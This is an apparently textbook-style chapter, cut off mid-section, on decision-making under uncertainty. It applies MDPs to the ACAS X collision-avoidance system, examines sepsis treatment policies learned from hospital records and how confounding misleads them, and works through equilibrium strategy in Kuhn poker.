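Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS II by hand over several decades. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the main steps. The system extends both flight paths in straight lines and intervenes if the time to closest approach and the predicted miss distance are both small. It then calculates how much separation a standard climb and a standard descent would give, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds. It picks the direction that gives more separation, and the gentlest rate that gives enough. Many other rules compensate for sensor errors and for pilots who respond differently. These rules interact, so engineers find it hard to change one without disrupting others.

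For ACAS X, engineers specify instead what may happen and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer works out when to alert. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, developed an early version at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Its simplest form, for two aircraft that meet head-on, has five state variables:

- the altitude of the other aircraft relative to one's own;
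- the vertical rate of one's own aircraft;
- the vertical rate of the other aircraft;
- the time left until the two lose horizontal separation, up to 40 seconds;
- the current advisory, with the number of seconds before the pilot responds to it.

The countdown in the last variable preserves the Markov property because it distinguishes a pilot who heard "climb" four seconds ago and is about to climb from one who has just heard it and will fly on as before for a while. Dividing the continuous variables into steps, such as 100 feet of altitude, gives 8.7 million states.

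Once a second, the system can stay silent or issue an advisory to climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute. It can later withdraw the advisory, strengthen it to 2,500 feet a minute or reverse its direction. The penalty is 1 for a near collision, 0.01 for a first advisory, 0.009 for a strengthening and 0.01 for a reversal, and each second without an advisory brings a reward of 0.0001. If we ignore the smaller terms, a first advisory is worth issuing when it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than one percentage point.

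The model represents the other pilot's intentions as random acceleration. Each second, it draws the other aircraft's vertical acceleration from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared. It does the same for the system's own aircraft whenever its pilot is not carrying out an advisory. The model does not include a destination for the other aircraft or any reaction to nearby aircraft.

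Dynamic programming fills in the table backwards from the moment when no time remains. At that point, a state has a cost of 1 if the altitudes differ by less than 100 feet and 0 otherwise. The Bellman equation, minimising cost instead of maximising reward, then gives the costs for each earlier second in turn. The calculation took less than a minute on one processor core and produced a 263-megabyte table.

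In flight, the system only has to look up the current state in the table and choose the action with the lowest penalty. In one simulated encounter, the penalties were 0.012 for a descent, 0.013 for no advisory and 0.020 for a climb. The system advised a descent and later strengthened it, and the aircraft passed 396 feet apart vertically. In the same encounter, TCAS II advised a climb and reversed it ten seconds later, and the aircraft passed 94 feet apart vertically.

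When both aircraft are flying level at almost the same altitude and are still well apart, the table's best action is often to wait a few seconds to see which one ends up higher, because an immediate advisory might be unnecessary or need reversing. This surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. TCAS II has no such delay, because a single straight-line forecast gives no reason to wait. Other features of the table merely reflect the model's simplifications. For example, the simplest table never starts an alert in the last five seconds, because its model assumes that the pilot always takes five seconds to react. This changes if the model gives faster reactions some probability.

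Real aircraft also turn, and adding the horizontal variables would have made the table larger than a terabyte. But the advisories are purely vertical and don't affect horizontal motion, so it is an exogenous input, like demand in restocking. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos therefore calculate a second table of how likely the aircraft are to lose horizontal separation after one second, two seconds and so on, and average the costs in the vertical table, weighted by those probabilities. The two tables together take up 500 megabytes.

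### Acting as if the uncertainty were about to end

The system never knows the state exactly. In Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos's sensor model, the standard error is 50 feet for distance readings and 10 degrees for direction readings, and altitude reports come in steps of 25 feet. The system combines these readings into a belief state. Finding the best action for every possible belief would take far too much computation, so the system uses an approximation called *QMDP*.

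Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, for an agent that can see the state. The table of costs holds these values with the sign reversed. QMDP values an action in belief b at

Q(b, a) = Σ b(s) Q(s, a), summing over the states s,

and chooses the action with the highest value. Unlike a rule that acts on the most probable state, this takes full account of present uncertainty, so QMDP would give an advisory even if the aircraft had a 60% chance of passing safely. What QMDP ignores is future uncertainty, because Q(s, a) is the value for an agent that will see the state from the next step onwards.

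In the tiger problem, QMDP gives listening a value of −1 + 10 = 9, as if the agent would see the tiger straight afterwards. Opening a door beats 9 only when one side leads by at least three reports, so QMDP happens to find the best policy. If we add a "wait" action that carries no penalty and reveals nothing, QMDP gives it a value of 0 + 10 = 10. That is more than the value of listening, and more than the value of opening a door unless the agent is certain where the tiger is. The agent therefore waits for ever and earns nothing, although listening until one side leads by three would still earn 5.2. In the original problem, the agent listened only because listening was the way to put off the choice with the smallest penalty.

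Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos note that QMDP tends to fail when some actions reduce uncertainty much more than others, but they expected it to do well here because advisories hardly affect what the sensors reveal. A new reading arrives every second whether the aircraft climbs, descends or flies level, so the agent gets information even while it waits. It also cannot wait indefinitely, because the time to the encounter decreases whatever it does. QMDP still overestimates how much the next reading will reduce uncertainty, which can make it too willing to wait.

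The case for QMDP is weaker for a drone whose camera covers only part of the sky, since turning the drone changes what it can see and QMDP would assign no value to bringing another aircraft into view. Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*, use an MDP when sensors locate the other aircraft precisely and a POMDP when they do not.

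### Simulated gains over TCAS II

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos ran the early version and TCAS II through the same simulated encounters, with these results.

| Encounters | Sensors | Near collisions per million, new system | Near collisions per million, TCAS II | Encounters with an alert, new system | Encounters with an alert, TCAS II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on, random accelerations | perfect | 3 | 169 | 69% | 99% |
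| Three-dimensional, random accelerations | perfect | 1 | 61 | 72% | 99% |
| Three-dimensional, random accelerations | noisy | 29 | 75 | 75% | 99% |
| Modelled on radar records | perfect | 61 | 154 | 12% | 47% |
| Modelled on radar records | noisy | 70 | 143 | 20% | 50% |

The first three rows favor the new system because the simulated aircraft moved much as its own model assumes. In the last row, which is the most realistic, the new system had half as many near collisions as TCAS II and issued fewer than half as many alerts. But it strengthened its advisories more often, in 11% of encounters compared with 1% for TCAS II.

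The table also gives a rough upper limit on the harm from QMDP, because even the best possible treatment of hidden information should not do better than perfect sensors. In the encounters modelled on radar records, perfect sensors prevented only 9 more near collisions per million, although they also removed two-fifths of the alerts. In the artificial encounters, most of which were nearly head-on, they prevented 28 of 29 near collisions. QMDP accounts for less than the whole of each gap, because part of it comes from the sensor noise itself, which no decision rule can remove.

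By 2012 a larger team had tuned the system on more than 100,000 real encounters as well as simulated ones. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that it reduced collision risk by 47% and alerts by 40% compared with TCAS II. About half of all TCAS II resolution advisories in the United States occurred when aircraft were deliberately passing 500 feet apart vertically. In those encounters, the new system gave 56% fewer alerts.

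On approaches to parallel runways, however, the system gave 38% more advisories than TCAS II. A pilot lined up with the next runway intends to stay there, but the model did not include such approaches. It treated the other aircraft as drifting at random, so that aircraft might cross over at any moment. Kochenderfer and colleagues suggest that a solution may require more information from the other aircraft and a separate table for this procedure.

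Designers could instead assume the worst about the other pilot. Some systems intervene if any possible manoeuvre by the other aircraft would cause a collision, but this produces frequent false alarms, which make pilots less likely to comply. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tried a milder version, in which the calculation uses the worst of three levels of random acceleration at each step. In encounters modelled on radar records, this cut near collisions by two-thirds compared with their ordinary table, while the share of encounters with an alert rose from 93% to 96%. Raising the penalty for an alert from 0.01 to 0.1 then lowered that share to 83%, but near collisions increased tenfold. The choice of penalties can therefore matter as much as the model of the other aircraft.

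### When both aircraft have a system

Another player can be treated as part of the environment if it follows a fixed rule. The pilot of an aircraft without a collision avoidance system can be treated this way, because that pilot has not studied the ACAS X table and planned around it. Random acceleration is therefore the right kind of model, though it may describe the pilot poorly. If the other aircraft also has a collision avoidance system, its movements depend on what the first system does. Both crews want to avoid a collision, so neither has to fear being exploited, but there is a danger that both aircraft will climb.

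TCAS II prevents this by sending a short message. When it advises its own pilot to climb, it also tells the other aircraft not to climb. If both systems choose the same direction at the same time, the aircraft with the higher identification number reverses its choice. Like the far richer conventions that bridge partners use, this one works because both sides adopted it in advance.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos compared several ways of coordinating two aircraft that both carry the new system. One method solved a single MDP for the pair and had each aircraft carry out its half of the joint plan. With perfect sensors, this led to 8 near collisions per million encounters, compared with 12 for TCAS II. With noisy sensors, it led to 165, compared with 14 for TCAS II. Each system used its own readings, and sometimes both estimated that their own aircraft was the higher one, so both aircraft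 carried out the same half of the plan.

In the best method, which was simpler, each system planned as if the other aircraft moved at random, and the second to choose had to pick the best action that the first system's message allowed. With noisy sensors, this led to 7 near collisions per million. The method gave alerts in 41% of encounters, compared with 30% for the joint plan, because it did not assume the other aircraft would help. Solving the full problem, with two systems that observe different things, was infeasible, but a single message prevented most of the damage. The airliner version of ACAS X keeps the TCAS II messages so that old and new systems can work together.

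### Pilots who do something else

An advisory has no effect until a pilot acts on it. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that a system optimised for pilots who always respond in the same way becomes less safe when their responses vary. The remedy is to model the pilot's response as random and treat it as part of the hidden state. In the 2011 version, a pilot who has not yet responded to a first advisory does so with probability 1/6 each second, and the system uses the aircraft's vertical rate to update its belief about the pilot's response.

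Suppose one pilot in ten never responds, and the others follow that rule. A pilot who follows the rule has a 16% chance of not having responded after ten seconds. If the aircraft has not moved by then, the probability that its pilot will never respond rises from 10% to 41%, and after 20 seconds without movement it is 81%. A system that keeps updating this belief can stop relying on the pilot without a special rule. However, the 2011 models do not include pilots who move in the opposite direction to the advisory, and Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos caution that the belief may become unstable if the pilot's behavior does not fit the model.

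On 1 July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing all 71 people on board. TCAS II had advised one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew descended instead, because an air traffic controller had told them to, and the second crew descended as advised. Kochenderfer and colleagues conclude that the system could have prevented the collision by detecting that the first crew was not complying and reversing the second crew's advisory.

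The coordination messages contained each system's advisory, which was no longer a good guide to what its aircraft would do. If the second system had followed the instruction not to climb, it could not have advised the manoeuvre that could have saved both aircraft. The controller was a third decision maker whom neither system could observe. Engineers later added a rule to TCAS II for this situation. A more general solution is to weight the other aircraft's observed motion heavily enough to override what its advisory implies.

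### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an airliner approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with an Army helicopter, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), lists many failings, including the design of the helicopter routes, heavy reliance on pilots to keep apart by sight, and gaps in both aircraft's collision avoidance equipment. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, the helicopter had no integrated traffic alerting system, and a blocked radio transmission kept its crew from hearing part of an instruction to pass behind the airliner.

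The airliner carried TCAS II, which gave a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision but no resolution advisory. To limit nuisance alerts, its designers had blocked resolution advisories for aircraft descending below 900 feet above the ground. In simulations presented to the board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026), ACAS Xa, the airliner version of the new system, gave the traffic advisory eight seconds earlier. But ACAS Xa has the same altitude limits, so it would not have advised the crew to climb either. When the investigators lowered the limit to 300 feet in the simulation, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%. Equipping the helicopter with ACAS Xr, a developmental helicopter version, reduced the risk by more than 50%, with no change to the airliner's TCAS II.

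Improving the table does not help where a separate rule prevents its use. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos had suggested adding height above the ground to the state and attaching a large penalty to descend advisories near the ground. The optimisation could then balance the risk of hitting the ground against the risk of a collision, instead of relying on a fixed cut-off.

By January 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration had approved standards for ACAS Xa, while ACAS Xr was still under development, Wagner told the board. The family also includes ACAS Xu for large drones and ACAS sXu for small ones, according to *ACAS X*, an overview from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC. The pilots' union ALPA reports in *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026) that the NTSB wants both new and existing aircraft to move to ACAS X. The NTSB also criticised a bill in Congress, the ALERT Act, for requiring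 only a study of whether lower altitude limits for ACAS Xa are feasible.

On 7 December 2026 congressional negotiators agreed on the text of another bill, the ROTOR Act. It would require aircraft to carry ADS-B In, equipment that receives the satellite-based positions other aircraft broadcast (Senate Commerce Committee, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*, 2026). The requirement would take effect in 2031 (Walsh, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, 2026). ACAS X can use these broadcasts as well as transponder replies, so the requirement would leave less of the state hidden.

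## Treating sepsis: what an MDP learned from records leaves out

Nobody can write down how a critically ill patient will respond to a drug the way the designers of ACAS X could write down how aircraft move, so researchers have tried to learn the probabilities from hospital records. Doctors chose the treatments in those records, often for reasons that nobody recorded.

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's own response to an infection. In septic shock, its most dangerous form, blood pressure stays too low even after doctors have given fluids through a vein. They then add *vasopressors*, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. More than 40% of hospital patients with septic shock die, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Too little treatment leaves the organs short of blood, but too much fluid can collect in the lungs. Doctors disagree about the right balance and must reconsider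 it every few hours as the patient's condition changes, so an MDP seems a natural model.

### From records to a policy

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. The researchers built it from records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals.

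The MDP divides up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour steps. The data for each step consist of 48 variables, including the patient's age, vital signs, blood tests and treatment so far. A clustering algorithm sorts these records into 750 groups of similar cases, and each group is a state. Two more states represent discharge and death. Each action combines one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 actions. The reward is 100 if the patient survives for 90 days and −100 if the patient dies, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step.

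The team estimated the transition probabilities by counting. If doctors gave a certain dose 200 times in one state, and 30 of those patients were in a second state four hours later, the estimated probability of that transition is 15%. The team left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, to limit the system to doses that doctors used fairly often. It then solved the MDP by *policy iteration*, Ronald Howard's method. This starts with any policy, calculates the value of every state under it, switches each state to the action that is best according to those values, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

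The final policy recommends less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients in the 128 hospitals were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have raised that to 30%.

### Scoring a policy on other doctors' patients

Researchers cannot replay a patient's record under a new policy, as a shop can replay past demand, because a different dose would have changed what happened next. They can instead use *importance weighting*, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors did what the new policy would have done. For each step, they divide the probability that the new policy gives the actual dose by the probability that doctors gave it in that state. They multiply these ratios over the whole stay to get the patient's weight. In a one-step problem where doctors use a drug half the time and the new policy always uses it, each treated patient has a weight of 2 and each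 untreated patient has a weight of 0.

Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of their model from different clusterings and kept the one whose value had the highest lower confidence bound. On data from the 128 hospitals, they estimated its value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. They also found that the death rate was lowest among patients who received close to the recommended doses, and rose as the doses given differed more from those recommended.

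The first result is implausibly good. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) gives a rough conversion from values to death rates for models of this type. If a fraction m of patients die and stays last T steps, the value is about 100 × (1 − 2m) × γ^T. Stays in the Boston data average 14 steps, so the doctors' value of 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of 17%, close to the actual 16.4%, and the policy's 84.5 corresponds to about 1%. Better dosing is very unlikely to prevent more than nine in ten deaths from sepsis, so the estimate probably depends heavily on patients who were unusually healthy or had unusually short stays.

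Gottesman and colleagues show how that can happen. They trained a similar policy with 750 states and tried to score it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of these patients had received the policy's recommended doses throughout, and their stays lasted 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always gave the doctors' most common dose matched the whole treatment of only 167 patients. A policy of never treating anyone scored highest on one standard estimator, because only patients well enough to need neither treatment could count towards that score.

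Komorowski and colleagues tried to use every patient by assuming that their policy gives the recommended dose 99% of the time and some other dose the remaining 1%. This helps less than it seems to, because a single disagreement between doctor and policy can still divide a patient's weight by more than 2,000. That figure assumes that the 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions and that doctors were as likely to give the recommended dose as the one they gave.

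### A helpful drug that looks harmful

A larger database would provide more matching patients but would not solve a second problem. Suppose half the patients in one recorded state are mild cases and half are severe, and the record does not distinguish them. A drug cuts deaths from 10% to 5% in mild cases and from 50% to 40% in severe ones. Doctors can tell the difference at the bedside and give the drug to 20% of the mild cases and 80% of the severe ones.

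| Patients | Share of the state | Death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mild, treated | 10% | 5% |
| Mild, untreated | 40% | 10% |
| Severe, treated | 40% | 40% |
| Severe, untreated | 10% | 50% |

Four in five treated patients are severe cases and four in five untreated patients are mild ones, so 33% of treated patients die, compared with 18% of untreated patients. The best policy under an MDP learned from these records is therefore to withhold the drug, even though it helps everyone. The MDP predicts that this will lower the death rate from 25.5% to 18%. In fact the rate would rise to 30%, whereas giving everyone the drug would lower it to 22.5%.

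Statisticians call this *confounding*. The hidden severity is a *confounder* because it affects both the treatment and the outcome. The usual checks do not reveal it. Importance weighting counts each untreated patient twice and ignores the rest, so it too gives the bad policy a death rate of 18%. Patients whose treatment matched the policy died less often than the others, as they did in the AI Clinician study. The model also exactly reproduces the overall death rate under the doctors' care.

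More patients would only make the wrong answer more precise, because the same records could have come from a hospital where all patients in the state were alike and the drug really did raise the death rate from 18% to 33%. Gottesman and colleagues therefore conclude that statistics alone cannot verify that a database contains every confounder, and that someone who knows the disease has to judge whether it does. In their experiments, learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, who in the records had mostly received aggressive treatment and often died anyway.

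Doctors' aims can also change without being recorded in the data. When they no longer expect a patient to live, they may stop vasopressors, and the patient soon dies for reasons that have little to do with the change in dose. Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients who seemed to fit this pattern. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes a "palliative confounder" in intensive-care data and finds that standard evaluation fails to detect models that have learned from it.

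### The dispute over the AI Clinician

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed to an odd result in the original paper. In most of the 500 versions, a policy of giving no drugs scored better than the doctors. They blamed importance weighting, which gives almost no weight to patients whose doctors departed from the policy, so a policy can improve its score by disagreeing with the doctors in hard cases.

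Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that the no-drug score reflected only the healthiest patients, but denied that the same bias explained their own policy's score, because that policy gives more vasopressor than doctors do. This shows that the method did not simply favour doing nothing, but a policy's score can exclude difficult patients in other ways. They also argued that importance weighting discards patients whose doctors disagreed with the policy, whether the doctor or the policy was right. That is true, but the discarded patients can still be atypical. In the example above, those left out of the policy's score are mostly severe cases, and a third of them died.

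Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy to show that their transition probabilities fitted the data. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, close to the real rate of 22.5%. The example's model would also pass that test, even though it gets the effect of the drug backwards.

Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour steps. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and a vasopressor can restore it. The averaged record may then show a patient with normal pressure who received a vasopressor, and a model could learn that such patients should get one. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse and called it a compromise given the available data. Jeter and colleagues also thought that rewarding only survival would hide the link between doses and blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues defended that choice by citing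 trials in which treatments that improved short-term measurements led to more deaths.

The reply was clearly stronger on one point. Jeter and colleagues had tried to reproduce the system and showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low for hours while their version recommended no treatment. But they had used hourly steps, their own model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, so this one case is weak evidence about the original system.

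Komorowski and colleagues also stressed that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept and far from ready for patients. The original paper had claimed that the value of the system's choices was "on average reliably higher than human clinicians", which the evidence did not support. The paper's other main finding, that deaths were lowest where doctors had followed the policy, did not show that the policy was better either. When Gottesman and colleagues plotted deaths against the gap between actual and recommended doses, they got similar U-shaped curves for their learned policy, for random doses and for no treatment, because sicker patients receive larger doses.

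Learned policies can also depend on arbitrary choices. Gottesman and colleagues grouped the same patients into 100 states five times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The policies learned from the later groupings agreed with the first policy on 26% of treatment choices. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare* reports similar sensitivity to the input variables, the length of each time step, the reward and the random seed.

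Komorowski and some of the disputed system's other creators had already joined its critics in setting standards for such studies. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) advise readers to ask whether the system had all the information that doctors used, how many patients the evaluation actually relied on, and whether the policy would behave as intended in future use. They expect reinforcement learning to be most reliable for refining what doctors already do.

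### What memory can repair

The AI Clinician can assign a recovering patient and a deteriorating one to the same state if their latest readings are similar. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that the patient's true condition is partly hidden and that a POMDP could represent it. Such a model would carry a probability distribution over severity from one step to the next. A neural network with memory can achieve something similar by processing the whole record.

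This removes the confounding if the doctors relied on the same history. In the example, suppose that the trend of a blood test indicates the right severity 80% of the time, and that doctors go by the trend alone, treating 80% of patients with a bad trend and 20% of those with a good one. Among patients with the same trend, treatment no longer depends on severity, so treated and untreated patients can be compared fairly. The drug lowers the death rate from 42% to 33% among patients with a bad trend and from 18% to 12% among those with a good one, so a policy that takes the trend into account will correctly give everyone the drug.

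Now suppose that the doctors judge severity by looking at the patient, as in the original example, and nobody records what they see. The trend is still right 80% of the time. Among patients with a bad trend, 38% of the treated and 30% of the untreated die. Among those with a good trend, 22.5% of the treated and 12% of the untreated die. The drug looks harmful in both groups, and the trend would have to be right about 96% of the time for the drug to look helpful in both.

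The belief update for a POMDP assumes that the agent chose its actions from its own belief, so the choice by itself gives no new information about the hidden state. But a doctor's choice raises the probability that the patient is a severe case from 50% to 80%. A modeller can allow for this by letting the doctor's choice depend on the hidden severity. The model then has seven unknowns: the share of severe cases, two treatment rates and four death rates. The records for this state supply only three numbers, the share of patients treated and the death rate with and without treatment. Many different estimates of the drug's effect fit these numbers equally well, and only further assumptions or other data can narrow the range.

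A randomised trial provides such data. If a coin flip determines who gets the drug, the treated and untreated groups contain the same mix of mild and severe cases, even if no one can measure severity. Then 22.5% of the treated patients and 30% of the untreated patients die.

### A rule for starting vasopressin

The most prominent recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), concerns a narrower decision. Doctors usually begin with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may later add another, vasopressin. OVISS used reinforcement learning to derive a rule for when to add it from the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. The model used one-hour steps, and the only decision was whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined survival with short-term measures such as blood pressure, so the design avoids several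 of the complaints about the AI Clinician.

The researchers then applied the rule to the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. Doctors had given vasopressin to 31% of them; under the rule, 87% would have received it. Patients would also have started vasopressin while on a lower dose of norepinephrine, with a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when care agreed with the rule (95% confidence interval 9% to 27%).

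Doctors tend to add vasopressin when a patient is getting worse, so severity is an obvious confounder. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) describes findings that patients who started vasopressin at higher norepinephrine doses died more often, and attributes this to how ill they were at that point rather than to the exact timing. OVISS adjusted for many signs of severity, but its data did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors controlled that source.

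Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that a missing confounder could explain the whole result if it were associated with both agreement with the rule and the risk of death by a factor of 1.46. By the same formula, a factor of about 1.27 would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. In the worked example, severity multiplies the chance of treatment by four and the risk of death by at least five, but OVISS had already adjusted for much of the difference between patients.

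The team also checked whether agreement with the rule predicted something it could not affect, such as whether a death fell in an odd or even time block. It did not, which makes some errors less likely but does not rule out a hidden factor that influences death itself. In other checks, the result lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour steps, when they weighted all parts of the reward equally, and when they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95.

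Patients in septic shock often lack natural vasopressin, which is a biological reason to expect some benefit. But earlier randomised trials found no significant reduction in deaths, according to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician interviewed in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, does not think OVISS shows that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. The study is best read as a good reason to run a trial.

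One trial addresses a similar question. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes hospitals that switch in random order between two guidelines, which recommend vasopressin once norepinephrine reaches either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The main outcome is death within 28 days. The trial has 2,050 patients and was due to finish collecting its main data in July 2026, according to BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*. It can show whether starting earlier saves lives on average, but it does not test the OVISS rule, which also considers the patient's other readings.

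Researchers continue to learn policies from records. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, model steroid doses as an MDP with 24-hour steps and again validate the policy on past patients. The same problem arises in stroke treatment. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), which evaluates learned policies for stroke drugs on a registry of 129,000 patients, warns that a reward based on the patient's outcome can itself be confounded, because the outcome also reflects how ill the patient was to begin with. The paper proposes removing the part of the outcome that the patient's initial condition predicts. This can expose a false gain that comes from recorded severity, but it would change nothing in the worked example, because mild and severe patients there have the same record.

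### Trials with patients and doctors

A trial by Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, published in June 2026, tested the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice. It randomly assigned 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock either to less fluid and early vasopressors or to more fluid and later vasopressors. In the first day, the early-vasopressor group received about 1.1 litres less fluid, and 86.5% of its patients received a vasopressor, compared with 67.6% of the other group. Over 90 days, patients in both groups spent a median of 76 days alive and out of hospital. Fluid on the lungs occurred in 0.6% of the early-vasopressor group and 5.0% of the other group.

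This result does not support the idea that shifting from fluid to vasopressors would save many lives. But it does not refute the AI Clinician, which was built for intensive care and adjusts doses to each patient. Such a policy could help by giving some patients more fluid and others less, even if neither approach is better on average.

A trial can also test a policy that responds to the patient. *Personalized Hemodynamic Resuscitation Targeting Capillary Refill Time in Early Septic Shock* reports on a protocol that clinicians designed around how quickly colour returns to the skin after pressure. The analysis of 1,467 patients compared each patient under the protocol with patients under usual care, first on survival, then on time on life support, then on time in hospital. Patients under the protocol did better in 48.9% of comparisons and worse in 42.1%, a ratio of 1.16 with a confidence interval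 from 1.02 to 1.33. Most of the advantage came from less time on life support. A trial could test a policy learned from records in the same way.

In practice, a doctor would see the system's advice and then decide, perhaps using facts that the records lack. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues studied this with another system for fluids and vasopressors in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026). Using importance weighting on 6,928 past patients, they estimated that the system would have done better than the doctors overall, but this advantage disappeared in complex cases, such as those with abnormal readings in several organ systems.

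The researchers then gave 228 physicians descriptions of complex cases and had a panel of five sepsis experts rate every possible treatment. Without advice, physicians chose a treatment that the panel rated optimal 47.1% of the time. Always following the system's recommendation would have been optimal only 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw the recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, but the difference from unaided physicians was not statistically significant. When the advice was poor, many chose a dose close to the recommended one, and these adjusted choices were optimal far more often than choices further away. Physicians who instead saw a list of treatments to avoid did worse, at 42.9%. The effect of such a system on patients therefore depends on how doctors respond to its advice, which a score for the system's policy alone cannot measure.

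## Heads-up poker: hidden cards and an opponent who responds

A poker opponent holds cards that the player cannot see and, unlike a sepsis patient's illness, tries to adapt to defeat the policy it faces. Two-player poker is zero-sum, and researchers have long used it to test methods for handling hidden information and an adversary together.

Most of this research concerns heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. "Heads-up" means two people play, and "no-limit" means they may bet any amount up to all their chips. Each player gets two private cards, five shared cards appear face up in three stages, and the players bet before the first stage and after each one. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) gives the size of the game tree as more than 10^164 nodes. A game with only three cards is enough to show why an MDP is the wrong model.

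### Kuhn poker

Harold Kuhn introduced this game in *Simplified Two-Person Poker* in 1950. The deck consists of a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts an *ante* of one chip into the pot and gets one card. The first player either checks, which means passing, or bets one more chip. After a bet, the second player can call by matching it, or fold and give up the pot. After a check, the second player can also check or bet, and if the second player bets, the first player calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

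Neither player should ever call with the jack or fold the king, and the first player should check the queen, because an opponent with the jack would fold to a bet and one with the king would call. The hard questions are how often to bluff with the jack and how often to call with the queen. According to the encyclopedia article *Kuhn poker*, the second player has only one equilibrium strategy, which is to call a bet with the queen one time in three and, after a check, to bluff with the jack one time in three. The first player has a family of equilibrium strategies, one for each probability a from 0 to 1/3. In each, the first player bets the jack with probability a, bets the king with probability 3a, and checks the queen, calling a later bet with probability a + 1/3.

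The next table gives the first player's average winnings, in chips, against the second player's equilibrium strategy.

| First player's card | Bet | Check, then fold to a bet | Check, then call a bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1 | −1 | −3/2 |
| Queen | −1/2 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| King | 7/6 | 2/3 | 7/6 |

The best entries in the three rows average −1/18, which is the value of the game to the first player, as Miao also notes, so acting second is an advantage. Every row has a tie for best, so the first player could stop randomizing against this opponent without doing any worse. It randomizes only to keep the opponent from exploiting it.

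Now suppose the second player always folds the queen to a bet but otherwise follows the equilibrium. Betting the jack then wins the pot whenever the opponent has the queen, so the value of that bet rises from −1 to −1/2. Betting the king earns only 1, because the opponent always folds, while checking it still earns 7/6. One best response is to bet the jack, check the queen and the king, and call with either if the opponent bets. This policy is deterministic, as expected when the opponent's strategy is fixed and can be treated as part of the environment. It earns 1/9 of a chip per hand.

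An opponent who notices this policy will call every bet with the queen and stop bluffing with the jack. The policy then loses half a chip per hand, which makes its exploitability 4/9. The equilibrium strategy loses 1/18 of a chip per hand against both the timid opponent and the one who adapts, so it gives up the profit available from the timid opponent to limit its losses against the other.

### Why a bet has no value of its own

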